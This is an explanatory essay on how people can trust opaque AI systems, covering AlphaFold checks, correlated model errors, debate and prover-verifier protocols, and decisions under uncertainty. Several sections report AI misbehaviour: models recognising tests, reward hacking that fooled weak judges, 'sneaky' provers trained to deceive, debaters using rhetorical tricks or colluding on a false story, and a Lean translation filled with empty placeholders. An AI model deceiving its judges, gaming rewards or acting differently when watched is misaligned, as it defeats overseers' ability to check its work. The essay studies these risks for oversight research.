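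The best models in Kelly and colleagues' test made at least some errors of the first kind, since they could solve every group some of the time. But 73 per cent of all wrong answers involved visual perception, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. These results are a good reason to test a model on counting mugs before trusting it to do so, even if it has solved research problems.

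### Protein structures

AlphaFold is the best-known example of an opaque system whose answers people can check by experiment. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape affects what the protein does. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. Finding it by experiment can take months or years.

The first major test of AlphaFold 2 was CASP, a contest for predicting protein structures. Laboratories supply the sequences of proteins whose structures they have found, or are about to find, but have not published, so AlphaFold 2 could not have memorised the answers. Teams submit predictions, and the organisers compare them with the experimental results. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and scientists informally regard a score of about 90 as comparable with experiment.

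Laboratories now test AlphaFold's predictions in the course of ordinary work. In X-ray crystallography, researchers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and record how the rays scatter. The detectors lose part of the information needed to reconstruct the molecule, but researchers can recover it if they start with a model that closely resembles the protein. *AlphaFold two years on* describes many successes with AlphaFold predictions as the starting model, including cases where every model from the public archive of known structures had failed. Reconstruction usually fails when the starting model is badly wrong, so a success is evidence that the prediction was close. The evidence isn't fully independent, because the reconstruction can inherit mistakes from the starting model.

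AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. A score above 90 means very high confidence, while a score below 50 often marks a stretch with no fixed shape. Crystallographers' software converts these scores into estimates of how uncertain each position is. *An outlook on structural biology after AlphaFold* describes tools that trim the predictions, split them into separate parts and help researchers find and repair doubtful areas.

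Confidence scores like these can make an imperfect oracle much more useful. Suppose 10 of an oracle's 100 answers are wrong, and it gives low confidence to 20 answers, including 9 of the wrong ones. A laboratory that tests those 20 by experiment is left with 80 untested answers, only one of which is wrong. Without the scores, it would have to test nearly all 100 to leave so few errors.

But confidence scores are themselves predictions and can be wrong. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared AlphaFold 2's predictions with crystallographic data. Many matched very closely. The median difference between a prediction and the published structure was about 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), compared with 0.6 ångströms between two experimental structures of the same protein in different crystals. However, some predictions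 with very high confidence had whole sections bent or turned the wrong way. About one in ten amino acids with confidence scores above 90 was more than 2 ångströms out of place, which is longer than a typical chemical bond.

Terwilliger and colleagues therefore recommend treating the predictions as hypotheses that speed up experiments but don't replace them. AlphaFold 2 ignores drugs, metals and other molecules attached to a protein, and it usually returns a single shape even for a protein that switches between several. A biologist who wants to know a protein's general shape can often rely on a confident prediction, but one designing a drug to fit a small pocket should check that pocket by experiment. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs introduced in 2024, predicts how proteins bind to many other molecules, so the 2023 figures don't measure its accuracy.

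### Questions unlike the old ones

A record of past answers is evidence about answers to new questions only if the new questions resemble the old ones. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that for deep learning, past accuracy alone can't establish this resemblance. Training can produce many networks that do equally well on a test but behave differently in use. Since the networks are opaque, scientists can't easily tell which have learned a pattern that will continue to hold. In many fields, extreme cases are also more common than a bell curve would suggest, so even a large test may miss many kinds of them.

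Suppose one question in a thousand is of a rare kind that an oracle always gets wrong. A random set of 300 questions has a 74 per cent chance of containing none of that kind. The oracle then answers every test question correctly, and the claim that it fails less than 1 per cent of the time is true. But that rate applies to questions drawn in the same way as the test, and someone who asks a question of the rare kind will always get a wrong answer. People have most reason to consult an oracle about problems that nobody has solved, and those can't appear in a test that needs known answers.

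A system's track record in one place may not hold in another. Durán discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It reportedly did well in the United States, though critics say IBM exaggerated its success. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors. The local doctors may sometimes have been wrong, but a hospital in either country could not simply rely on the American record.

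A user can limit the track record to questions like her own, but then she has fewer of them. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that whether a doctor or a machine does better can depend on how broadly people define the task. For example, a machine might read 95 of 100 scans correctly and a doctor 92, but on the ten of those scans that are of children, the machine might get six right and the doctor nine. The parents of a sick child should care more about the second comparison, but ten scans are very weak evidence. Even ten correct readings out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of 26 per cent.

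Developers also update their systems. If a hospital tested last year's version 300 times and the developer has since retrained it, the hospital has no trials of the version it now uses. The hospital can rerun the old questions if the developer did not train the new version on them.

A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which would make its test results a poor guide to ordinary use. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that OpenAI found more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

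### Errors that different systems share

When there is no known correct answer to check against, a user can put the question to several systems and see whether they agree. Durán and Formanek give the example of two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other representing whole populations linked by travel. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though the second had 5 to 10 per cent more of the population falling ill. This agreement is good evidence that the predicted timing didn't come from a quirk in either design. It can't rule out a mistake in the starting conditions, because both simulations used the same ones.

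As with proof checkers, agreement between oracles is much weaker evidence if they share faults. If three oracles are each wrong on 10 per cent of questions and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on one question in a thousand. If half of each oracle's errors come from a shared fault, such as a false claim that appears throughout their training data, all three will be wrong on at least 5 per cent of questions, which is at least fifty times as often.

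AI models from different companies share many failures. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested visual perception and found that, before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra, all eight models failed on 461 of 2,876 items (16 per cent) in all three runs. If each model had failed on half of the items independently of the others, we would expect all eight to fail on about 11. Part of the overlap arises because some items are harder than others, but shared failures are a problem for a user who counts how many models agree, whatever their cause.

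*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) examined 8,573 wrong first attempts by 24 models at visual puzzles to find out why they failed. On tasks where at least five models failed, typically 80 per cent of the failures had the same cause, such as misjudging which way an object faces. Models that fail for the same reason can still give different wrong answers, and the user could then at least take the disagreement as a warning.

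Chandra and colleagues saw a similar pattern in physics. On the black-string problem, models from three developers all calculated the lengths of curves when the question required areas, at least without web access. A physicist who consulted only those three would have seen them agree on the wrong method. An experiment or a calculation by a different method would be a better check than a fourth model with similar training.

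## Using AI systems to judge each other's answers

People can have one AI system question or attack another's answer, instead of counting how many models agree. A weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, then decides which system is right. The judge needs to recognise a bad defence of an answer, but doesn't need to find the answer independently.

### Questioning a prover that nobody trusts

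In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover and accepts its claim only if the replies pass the verifier's checks. For example, a colour-blind man has two socks that look the same to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then brings them out and asks her whether he did. She can always tell if the colours differ, but if they are the same she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. If she answers correctly all twenty times, he has excellent evidence that the colours differ, though he still can't see the difference.

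The method works because he chooses at random, as in Freivalds' test. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on other people's work, proved that a fast verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE this way. These are the problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. PSPACE contains all of NP and probably many more problems, such as working out who wins a long board game if both sides play perfectly.

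Shamir's verifier checks claims about polynomials, so somebody first has to turn the problem into algebra. Nobody knows how to do that for a question that depends partly on human judgement, such as whether a safety report is fair.

### Two debaters and a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a contest that needs no algebra:

1. A person puts a question to two AI systems.
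2. Each system states its answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. One side's win is the other's loss.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller, who judges the debate, might not have thought of either point. Each debater looks for the most damaging reply to the last statement, so the debate follows one line of argument and can stay short. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which the researchers say people have to test by experiment.

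They also describe a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to some limit. Suppose Alice claims there are 19 up to 64, when there are 18. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 19, so at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice splits that range in half, and they continue until they reach a single number.

| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts |
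|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 11 and 8 | 11 and 7 |
| 33–64 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 3 |
| 49–64 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 49–56 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| 49–52 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 49–50 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Alice has now committed to the claim that 49 is prime. The judge only has to confirm that each pair of counts adds up to the one before, and that 49 is 7 × 7. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but Bob would then have led her to a different number that isn't prime. If she had said 18 at the start, she could have given true counts throughout, and Bob would have found no error. For numbers up to a trillion, this debate takes about 40 rounds.

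Irving and colleagues prove that if both sides play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can decide any question in PSPACE. A judge who reads a single answer with its certificate can decide questions in NP. If Bob may reply, the judge can also decide whether Alice has a claim that survives every possible objection, and each further turn adds another layer of claim and objection. Similarly, a beginner can tell who won a game of Go by counting the score, even if she could not have found any of the moves herself.

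Debates about practical matters can narrow in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which one AI system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The writer traces the calculation, the reviewer disputes a step that uses a software library, and the writer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can look up the version number without reading the rest of the code.

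### When neither side can find the flaw

Bob won the debate about primes because he could count the primes in each half himself. With less computing power, he might have known that Alice's total was wrong without knowing where the error was. RSA-2048 is a more extreme case. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, but Alice says it is, because it has no factor below some number *X* and none between *X* and its square root. One of those statements must be false, but Bob can't tell which without making progress on factoring RSA-2048. If he guesses and Alice keeps halving the range, he has to guess right about a thousand times in a row.

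In this case Bob could show the judge his quick test instead. But his own argument may be as long as Alice's, and the judge then has two complicated arguments and two debaters who each say the other has made a mistake somewhere. Elizabeth Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020, after it had come up in debates between people about physics. If one of an argument's thousand steps is wrong, a judge who checks a hundred at random has only a 10 per cent chance of finding it, and if the judge misses it, the argument looks sound.

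*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) offers one reply, a set of rules that let the honest side win with limited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that the rules require debaters to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Debaters could do this for the Riemann proof, but not for an argument with more steps than anyone could store.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different format, prover-estimator debate, in which Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low, and they debate that subclaim next. If one of Alice's 1,000 subclaims is false and neither side can tell which, Bob can rate each at 99.9 per cent. Alice can't reliably say which figure is wrong or in which direction, so Bob wins.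 Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find good enough estimates with not much more computation than Alice uses.

These rules can also defeat a true claim. If all 1,000 subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one, Bob can still doubt each of them slightly and so put the conclusion in doubt. Alice therefore needs a *stable* argument, whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. A programmer can offer many overlapping tests, so that doubt about any one of them hardly matters. The method suits mathematical proofs badly because a proof usually fails if a single step does. A proof checker is better where people can use one.

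The guarantee against dishonest provers also holds only on average over many questions, and it assumes that Bob finds a good reply to whatever strategy Alice settles on. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train systems to play this way and found that the systems exploited each other's weaknesses or stopped giving useful information. They attribute this to a mismatch between the theory and what training can find. However, the language model they started from had only about one billion weights and may have been too weak to play the game well.

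*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler method for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob either picks one to pursue or shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses. In the paper's example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. If there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support a claim that is false, at least 17 of those 66 are incorrect or don't support it. Bob has about a one in four chance of catching her by picking one of the 66 at random. If she says that only 50 support it, a single bad paper would overturn her conclusion, so Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive.

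If each paper depends on 99 others in the same way, and those on 99 more, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of following a lie through all three levels. About 190 attempts give him a 95 per cent chance of doing so at least once. Checking every claim at the bottom would mean examining nearly a million. Here the guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better unless it uses structure in the judge's verdicts. Their method still needs a stable argument and a judge who gets the last small question right.

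### Experiments with imperfect judges

Irving and colleagues began with a small test. Two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit and argued for different labels by revealing six pixels in total to a third program. The third program chose the right label 88.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.4 per cent when it saw six random pixels.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate in natural language. Two AI debaters read a science-fiction story and argued over three rounds for different answers to a question about it. The judges could not read the story, but software marked any quotation that matched it exactly. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they saw only the question and the options. For AI judges, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent. With a single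 adviser who argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong, human judges scored 78 per cent and AI judges 54 per cent. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the AI judges' accuracy, but making the single adviser more persuasive reduced it.

In that experiment the debaters knew more than the judges but did not necessarily reason better. A verified quotation can settle what happens in a story, but an oracle may rely on reasoning that no quotation can check. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) therefore let the judge see the whole problem. A strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles and argued for its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right.

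Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, and had no clear effect in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Rebuttals made no measurable difference. This fits poorly with the theory that debate gets its power from many rounds, though these problems may have been too simple to need more than one. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. In June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* and concluded that the judge must be above a certain level of ability to benefit.

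The newest large experiment with people gives debate modest support. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 judgements on little-known scientific topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the judges began with a false belief about their topic. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the share who chose the right statement rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. A single adviser produced no improvement. Guessing at random would give 50 per cent, so individual judges were still too often wrong to be relied on. A weighted vote among several judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

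Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79 per cent, though chance might explain that fall.

A debater can also win by style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In some debates one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case that it kept returning to. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them. A judge who would normally pick the culprit 60 per cent of the time might do so only about 51 per cent of the time if the liar used them. Liu and colleagues had kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may show a smaller effect,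 but training a system to win debates would also select for tricks that work.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind rewarded a model for mathematical solutions that a weaker model judged correct. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with a critic, 72.6 per cent without one, and 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded it using the true answers.

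That result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic's attacks grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. The limit fixed this, but it can stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

### Answerers with interests of their own

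Even debaters who know the truth and reason perfectly may not tell it. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models superintelligent answerers who know the right answer and a person who doesn't. Each answerer mainly wants the person to choose its answer, and if several give the winning answer, they share the credit. Each also receives a small payoff, ε, when the person ends up right, which is positive if the answerer has slight goodwill toward the person and negative if it has slight ill will. Another number, λ, is positive if evidence for the truth is more convincing than evidence for a falsehood, and negative if it is less convincing.

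The person adds up the evidence for each answer but forgets that the answerers selected it. A single answerer may therefore do best by confirming whatever the person already thinks. With several, each answers in turn after hearing the earlier ones. If they all agree, the person must accept the answer. Otherwise they present evidence over many rounds, and the answer with more supporters wins because it collects more evidence. If the numbers are equal, λ decides. When there are only two possible answers, Sornwanee proves the following:

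| Conditions | Even number of answerers | Odd number of answerers |
|---|---|---|
| Truth easier to support, slight ill will | All tell the truth | All give the false answer |
| Truth harder to support, slight goodwill | All give the false answer | All tell the truth |

When the truth is easier to support than a lie, two slightly malicious answerers will both tell the truth. If the first lied, the second could tell the truth, win the tie and take all the credit. The first foresees this, so it tells the truth, and the second agrees because contradicting it would lose. With a third answerer, all three lie. If the first two disagree, the third decides which of them wins, and it shares the credit with one other whichever side it joins. Its malice therefore leads it to choose the lie. The first two foresee this, so they lie as well.

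In the bottom row, both answerers lie even though both would prefer the person to be right. The lie wins ties, so an answerer who told the truth would lose to a rival who lied.

The theorems assume that every answerer has the same small ε, can find evidence for either answer, reasons perfectly about what the others will do, and makes no agreement with them. The limit on ε is important because if two answerers each lost a whole point whenever the person was right, the second would gain nothing by exposing the first one's lie, and both would lie. The person also has to know the signs of ε and λ to choose between an even and an odd number of answerers, and the model gives no way to find them out. The model does show that adding another answerer can turn a unanimous true answer into a unanimous false one.

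### Training a solver to write checkable answers

Developers can also train a solver to make its answers easier to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) train a small verifier to predict whether a solution is correct. They then train a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover to write incorrect solutions that the verifier also accepts. They retrain the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeat the cycle.

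During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with little time also got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, though nobody had trained the prover on their verdicts. But they got worse at checking the sneaky prover's solutions, because the same training had made it better at deceiving them. To train the verifier, developers must also know which solutions are correct. As with eliciting latent knowledge, they have to hope that what it learns on questions people can answer carries over to questions people can't.

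A model that has to satisfy a weak verifier solves fewer problems than one trained only to be right. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this "legibility tax" by using two models. One solves the problem without having to make its solution readable, and the other translates the solution into a form that the verifier can check. In the experiments, solutions became easier to follow without a loss of accuracy, but nobody has yet measured how much this helps people. The translation also has to be faithful to the solver's reasoning, since a readable argument for the right answer might leave that reasoning out.

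### When judges and solvers go wrong together

All these methods are weaker if the judge makes the same mistakes as the solver, and adding more AI judges does little to fix this. *SLMJury* (2026) found that the best jury of three small models was right 89.61 per cent of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single judge. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the judgments of a panel of any size can cut the variance of the error by at most half compared with a single judge.

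Mixing models from different developers may not help much either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that judges from different model families made related errors when given the same instructions. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three language models repeated another judge's confident mistake in 82 of 83 cases.

Defenders of debate can reply that a critic gives the judge a reason rather than a vote, and that one good reason can defeat any number of models that agree. But the critic can give that reason only if it notices the mistake. Irving and colleagues recommend debaters of equal strength, since a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. The easiest way to match them is to use two copies of one model, but two copies are also likely to miss the same mistakes. A developer who picks a different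 model as the critic may gain some independence but lose the match in strength.

Shared interests are harder to deal with. Debate makes one side's win the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other. Irving and colleagues warn that if developers rewarded both sides for seeming honest, the two could agree on a consistent but false story. Even with opposed rewards, training may produce systems that care about something besides winning, and two copies might care about the same thing. A user can plant known mistakes and see whether the critic reports them. This would catch a careless critic, but not one that recognises the test or stays silent only when the stakes are high.

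The judge is safest when she can check the last disputed claim without relying on either debater. If the debaters disagree about what a program does with a certain input, she can run it. If they disagree about two economic policies, they may narrow the dispute to how fast wages will grow in one industry, which she still can't look up.

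## Deciding whether to act on an unchecked answer

People who consult an oracle will often have to decide whether to act on its answer when they have checked what they can but some doubt remains, because waiting has drawbacks too. For example, a government may have to choose between two economic policies before anyone knows how fast wages will grow. Whether to act depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much harm could follow, and even a right answer can do harm.

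### Mistakes, wrong questions and slanted answers

An honest mistake becomes a catastrophe only if many people act on it before anyone notices, and they can't undo the damage. A thousand doctors who rely on their own judgement make different mistakes at different times, but if they all consult one oracle, they may make the same mistake in the same week.

*Intellectual Debt* (Zittrain, 2022) describes two cases from ordinary software. In 2012 the Royal Bank of Scotland applied a routine patch to the program that processed its transactions, and millions of customers could not withdraw money or make payments. One man spent a weekend in jail because he couldn't pay his bail. Boeing's 737 Max had software that pushed the plane's nose down if it seemed too high, and Boeing expected pilots to cope if a sensor gave the software a wrong reading. Airlines around the world stopped flying the Max after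 two of the planes crashed.

People made both of those mistakes, and both were discovered because the harm was sudden and obvious. An oracle's mistake could do far more damage if the harm took years to appear, as it would with a popular drug that slowly destroys the kidneys. No AI system's honest mistake is known to have caused harm on that scale.

A right answer to the wrong question is catastrophic if the question omits something very important and people act on the answer without noticing. Small cases are common, such as the agents that passed tests by taking shortcuts. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes another. A research team asked an automated system to translate into Lean an AI-generated disproof of Erdős's conjecture about points one unit apart. Lean's library lacked some of the number theory used in the argument, so the system filled the gap with placeholders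 that Lean accepted but that proved nothing. That failure did no lasting harm. But a city that asks for the cheapest way to keep its reservoirs full, and forgets to mention the river downstream, may dry up the river before it notices the omission.

A system might also slant its answers to bring about a particular outcome. To do great harm this way, it would have to predict how people will respond and write answers that pass their checks. It would probably also have to answer smaller questions honestly, or people would stop consulting it, so a record of honest answers is only weak evidence against this danger. Models have written false arguments for answers that their training rewarded, but they did so to score well on tests. There is no public evidence of a system slanting its advice as part of a long-range plan.

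Even an oracle on the user's side might have a reason to mislead her. Mattsson and colleagues point out that if an attacker receives the same advice as a defender, a false answer that fools them both may leave the defender better off in the long run.

### Correct answers that are dangerous to hold

A correct answer can be catastrophic if it gives someone a power that other people can't defend against in time. For example, an attacker can copy a method for breaking encryption in seconds, while defenders may need years to replace the systems it breaks.

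On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about discoveries of this kind. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had independently found flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that secure internet traffic. The flaws are in the mathematics behind those methods, so they were there from the start. The companies say the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

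The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have not disclosed the affected algorithms, their methods, or the exact dates of the discoveries. Three days before their statement, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, and two other agencies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". Anthropic had been much more open in July about its attacks on HAWK and a weakened version of AES, since neither affected any system in use. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes both attacks.

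VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this research, and it is unclear whether all of them did. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work. Khaleej Times (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, says the joint statement appears to confirm that the tests are continuing.

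The companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a good argument if adversaries would soon find the weaknesses anyway. Otherwise, a laboratory that looks for weaknesses produces findings that adversaries would want to steal.

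Secrecy also makes the discoveries hard to check. As *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out, anyone could verify the HAWK attack by running the code. Outsiders can't do that with the discoveries announced in December, so a bank deciding whether to replace its encryption has to trust the companies and the government.

Even a careful announcement can help an attacker. Mattsson and colleagues construct a game in which a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an AI system meant to help her can publicly prove which she is. Without the AI, the attacker can't tell, so he makes a minor attack that leaves her with a payoff of 2. With the AI, he knows that it would prove her strength if she were strong, so when it offers no proof, he infers that she is weak and launches a major attack. Her payoff is 3 when she is strong and −10 when she is weak, an average of −3.5,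 so she would be better off without the AI. Similarly, when Anthropic and OpenAI cleared the post-quantum standards, they pointed attackers toward older methods, though attackers would probably have started there anyway.

Developers can reduce the danger by giving their most powerful models only to approved users, as OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes done. This helps only if attackers can't pass as defenders. Mattsson and colleagues warn that an attacker might cooperate for several rounds to get valuable advice later.

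### Gradual dependence

People can also come to depend on a system that has never given them a disastrous answer. This dependence becomes catastrophic if the system fails at something essential after people have lost the ability to notice its failures or manage without it. Park considers this a more immediate problem than superintelligence. A model used for advice on military logistics or financial risk may be right often enough to become indispensable, even though nobody can examine the reasons for its answers.

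Banks already depend on software that few people understand. Zittrain reports that their core systems process trillions of dollars using COBOL, a programming language from the 1960s that most universities no longer teach. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid consultants hundreds of millions of dollars to replace its old systems, but it could still find people able to do the work.

Park worries that this will stop being true of mathematics. In 2026 George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in the subject, and Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half. Park blames budget cuts, restructuring and the idea that there is little point in paying people to do mathematics if machines can do it. The drop in admissions shows how quickly universities can stop training experts, but it is weak evidence that reliance on AI is the cause.

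### How sure people need to be

Suppose that acting on an answer gains *B* if the answer is right and costs *L* if it is wrong, while doing nothing has no effect. If the chance that the answer is right is *p*, acting gains *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is positive when

*p* > *L*/(*L* + *B*).

A restaurant that tries an oracle's pizza recipe might lose about as much from a bad pizza as it would gain from a good one, so the recipe is worth trying if it is more likely to be good than bad. If a wrong answer would do ten times as much harm as a right one would do good, the chance that the answer is right has to be above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. If it would do a thousand times as much harm, the chance has to be above 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 per cent.

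The 3/*n* rule is a cautious standard. It requires about 3,000 independent trials without a mistake to support a claim that an oracle errs at most once in 1,000 answers. Someone who initially considered every failure rate equally likely would, after *n* such trials, put the chance of a mistake on the next one at 1/(*n* + 2), and so would need only about 1,000 trials to put that chance at 1 in 1,000. But people seldom have even 1,000 past cases that closely resemble an important new question.

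The same rule can justify acting on weak evidence. Suppose replacing a bank's encryption early would waste £1 million if the December warning is mistaken and avoid £100 million in losses if it is right. The bank should start if the warning has more than about a 1 per cent chance of being right, even though the bank can't check it. The replacement may not last, though. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that Anthropic also announced a method that quantum computers could use against post-quantum encryption, but such threats remain largely hypothetical.

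### Where the rule fails

The rule works with averages, which makes sense if people can recover from a loss. Suppose a company makes 1,000 decisions, each with a 99.95 per cent chance of success and a possible loss of a thousand times the gain. Every decision satisfies the rule, but there is about a 39 per cent chance that at least one will fail. If one failure destroys the company, it loses the gains from its later decisions. In principle *L* should include those lost gains, but nobody knows what figure to use for a loss that would end a civilisation.

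Even for smaller disasters, *L* is often a guess. Suppose a committee is 99 per cent sure that the loss from a mistake would be ten times the gain, but allows a 1 per cent chance that it would be a million times the gain. The average loss is then about 10,000 times the gain, so the committee needs to be 99.99 per cent sure of the answer. If it put the chance of the larger loss at 1 in 10,000, it would need to be only 99.1 per cent sure. Nobody can measure such small chances for something that has never happened, so the rule can't settle these cases.

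Doing nothing may also cause harm. If that harm is *C*, the required chance of being right falls to (*L* − *C*)/(*L* + *B*). When *L* is a thousand times *B* and *C* is half of *L*, it falls from 99.9 per cent to about 50 per cent. For a patient who will certainly die without treatment, *C* is about as large as *L*, so even a small chance of a cure may be worth taking.

Waiting to replace encryption can cause irreversible loss. According to the NSA, quoted by CBS News, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. A hospital that replaces its encryption next year will protect its new records but not any copies that adversaries have already stored.

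### Intellectual debt

Doctors have long used drugs without knowing how they work. They prescribe modafinil to keep people awake, although its leaflet lists the mechanism as unknown. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, and Zittrain dates the explanation of how it works to 1995, though the pharmacologist John Vane had found a central part of it in 1971. Anyone who refused to take aspirin until it was explained would have gone without its pain relief for decades.

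Zittrain uses the term *intellectual debt* for discovering what works, using it, and leaving the explanation for later. This can be sensible, because people benefit from the answer early, and a successful drug may lead researchers to the theory behind it. But until someone explains why an answer works, it is hard to predict when it will stop working.

Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no difference, but Google's image recognition system classified it as guacamole with complete confidence. The system had been accurate on ordinary photographs, but nobody knew what it relied on, so nobody could predict which pictures would fool it. Zittrain thinks a system that identified cats in a way people recognise, such as by their whiskers and ears, would be harder to fool.

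The risks can grow faster than the number of unexplained answers, because the answers interact. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed a book about flies listed on Amazon for more than $1.7 million. One seller was automatically setting its price at 99.83 per cent of a rival's, probably to be slightly cheaper. The rival was setting its price at 127.059 per cent of the first seller's, probably because it didn't own a copy and planned to buy one if a customer ordered it. Each rule was sensible by itself, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 in every round, enough to take a $50 book past $1.7 million after 44 rounds.

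Anyone who saw both rules could have predicted this with a calculator. Predicting how thousands of opaque systems will respond to each other would be much harder. In 2010 automated trading wiped more than $1 trillion from the main US share indices for 36 minutes. No single firm has to be at fault in such a case, and a firm that tests only its own system may find nothing wrong.

Drugs have the same problem, because twenty drugs can be combined in more than a million ways, far too many to test. If chemists know that the body uses the same enzyme to break down two drugs, they can predict that one may build up when a patient takes both. Without that knowledge, doctors often discover a bad combination only when patients become ill.

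Zittrain proposes a "balance sheet" that records where people are using answers they can't explain. If an oracle turned out to be faulty, a hospital with such a record could quickly find every treatment that depended on it. Researchers could also use the record to decide which explanations to look for first. Zittrain also proposes that companies deposit widely used algorithms and data sets where academics could study them.

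### Alternatives to acting at once

When a new drug works in mice, companies next test it on a few volunteers, who can stop taking it. A small, reversible trial makes *L* smaller, so people can reasonably begin one with much less confidence in the answer. But a trial of 100 patients can easily miss a side effect that harms one in 1,000, or one that takes ten years to appear. Some actions can't be tried on a small scale. An engineered mosquito that spreads by itself, for example, may be impossible to recall after a single release.

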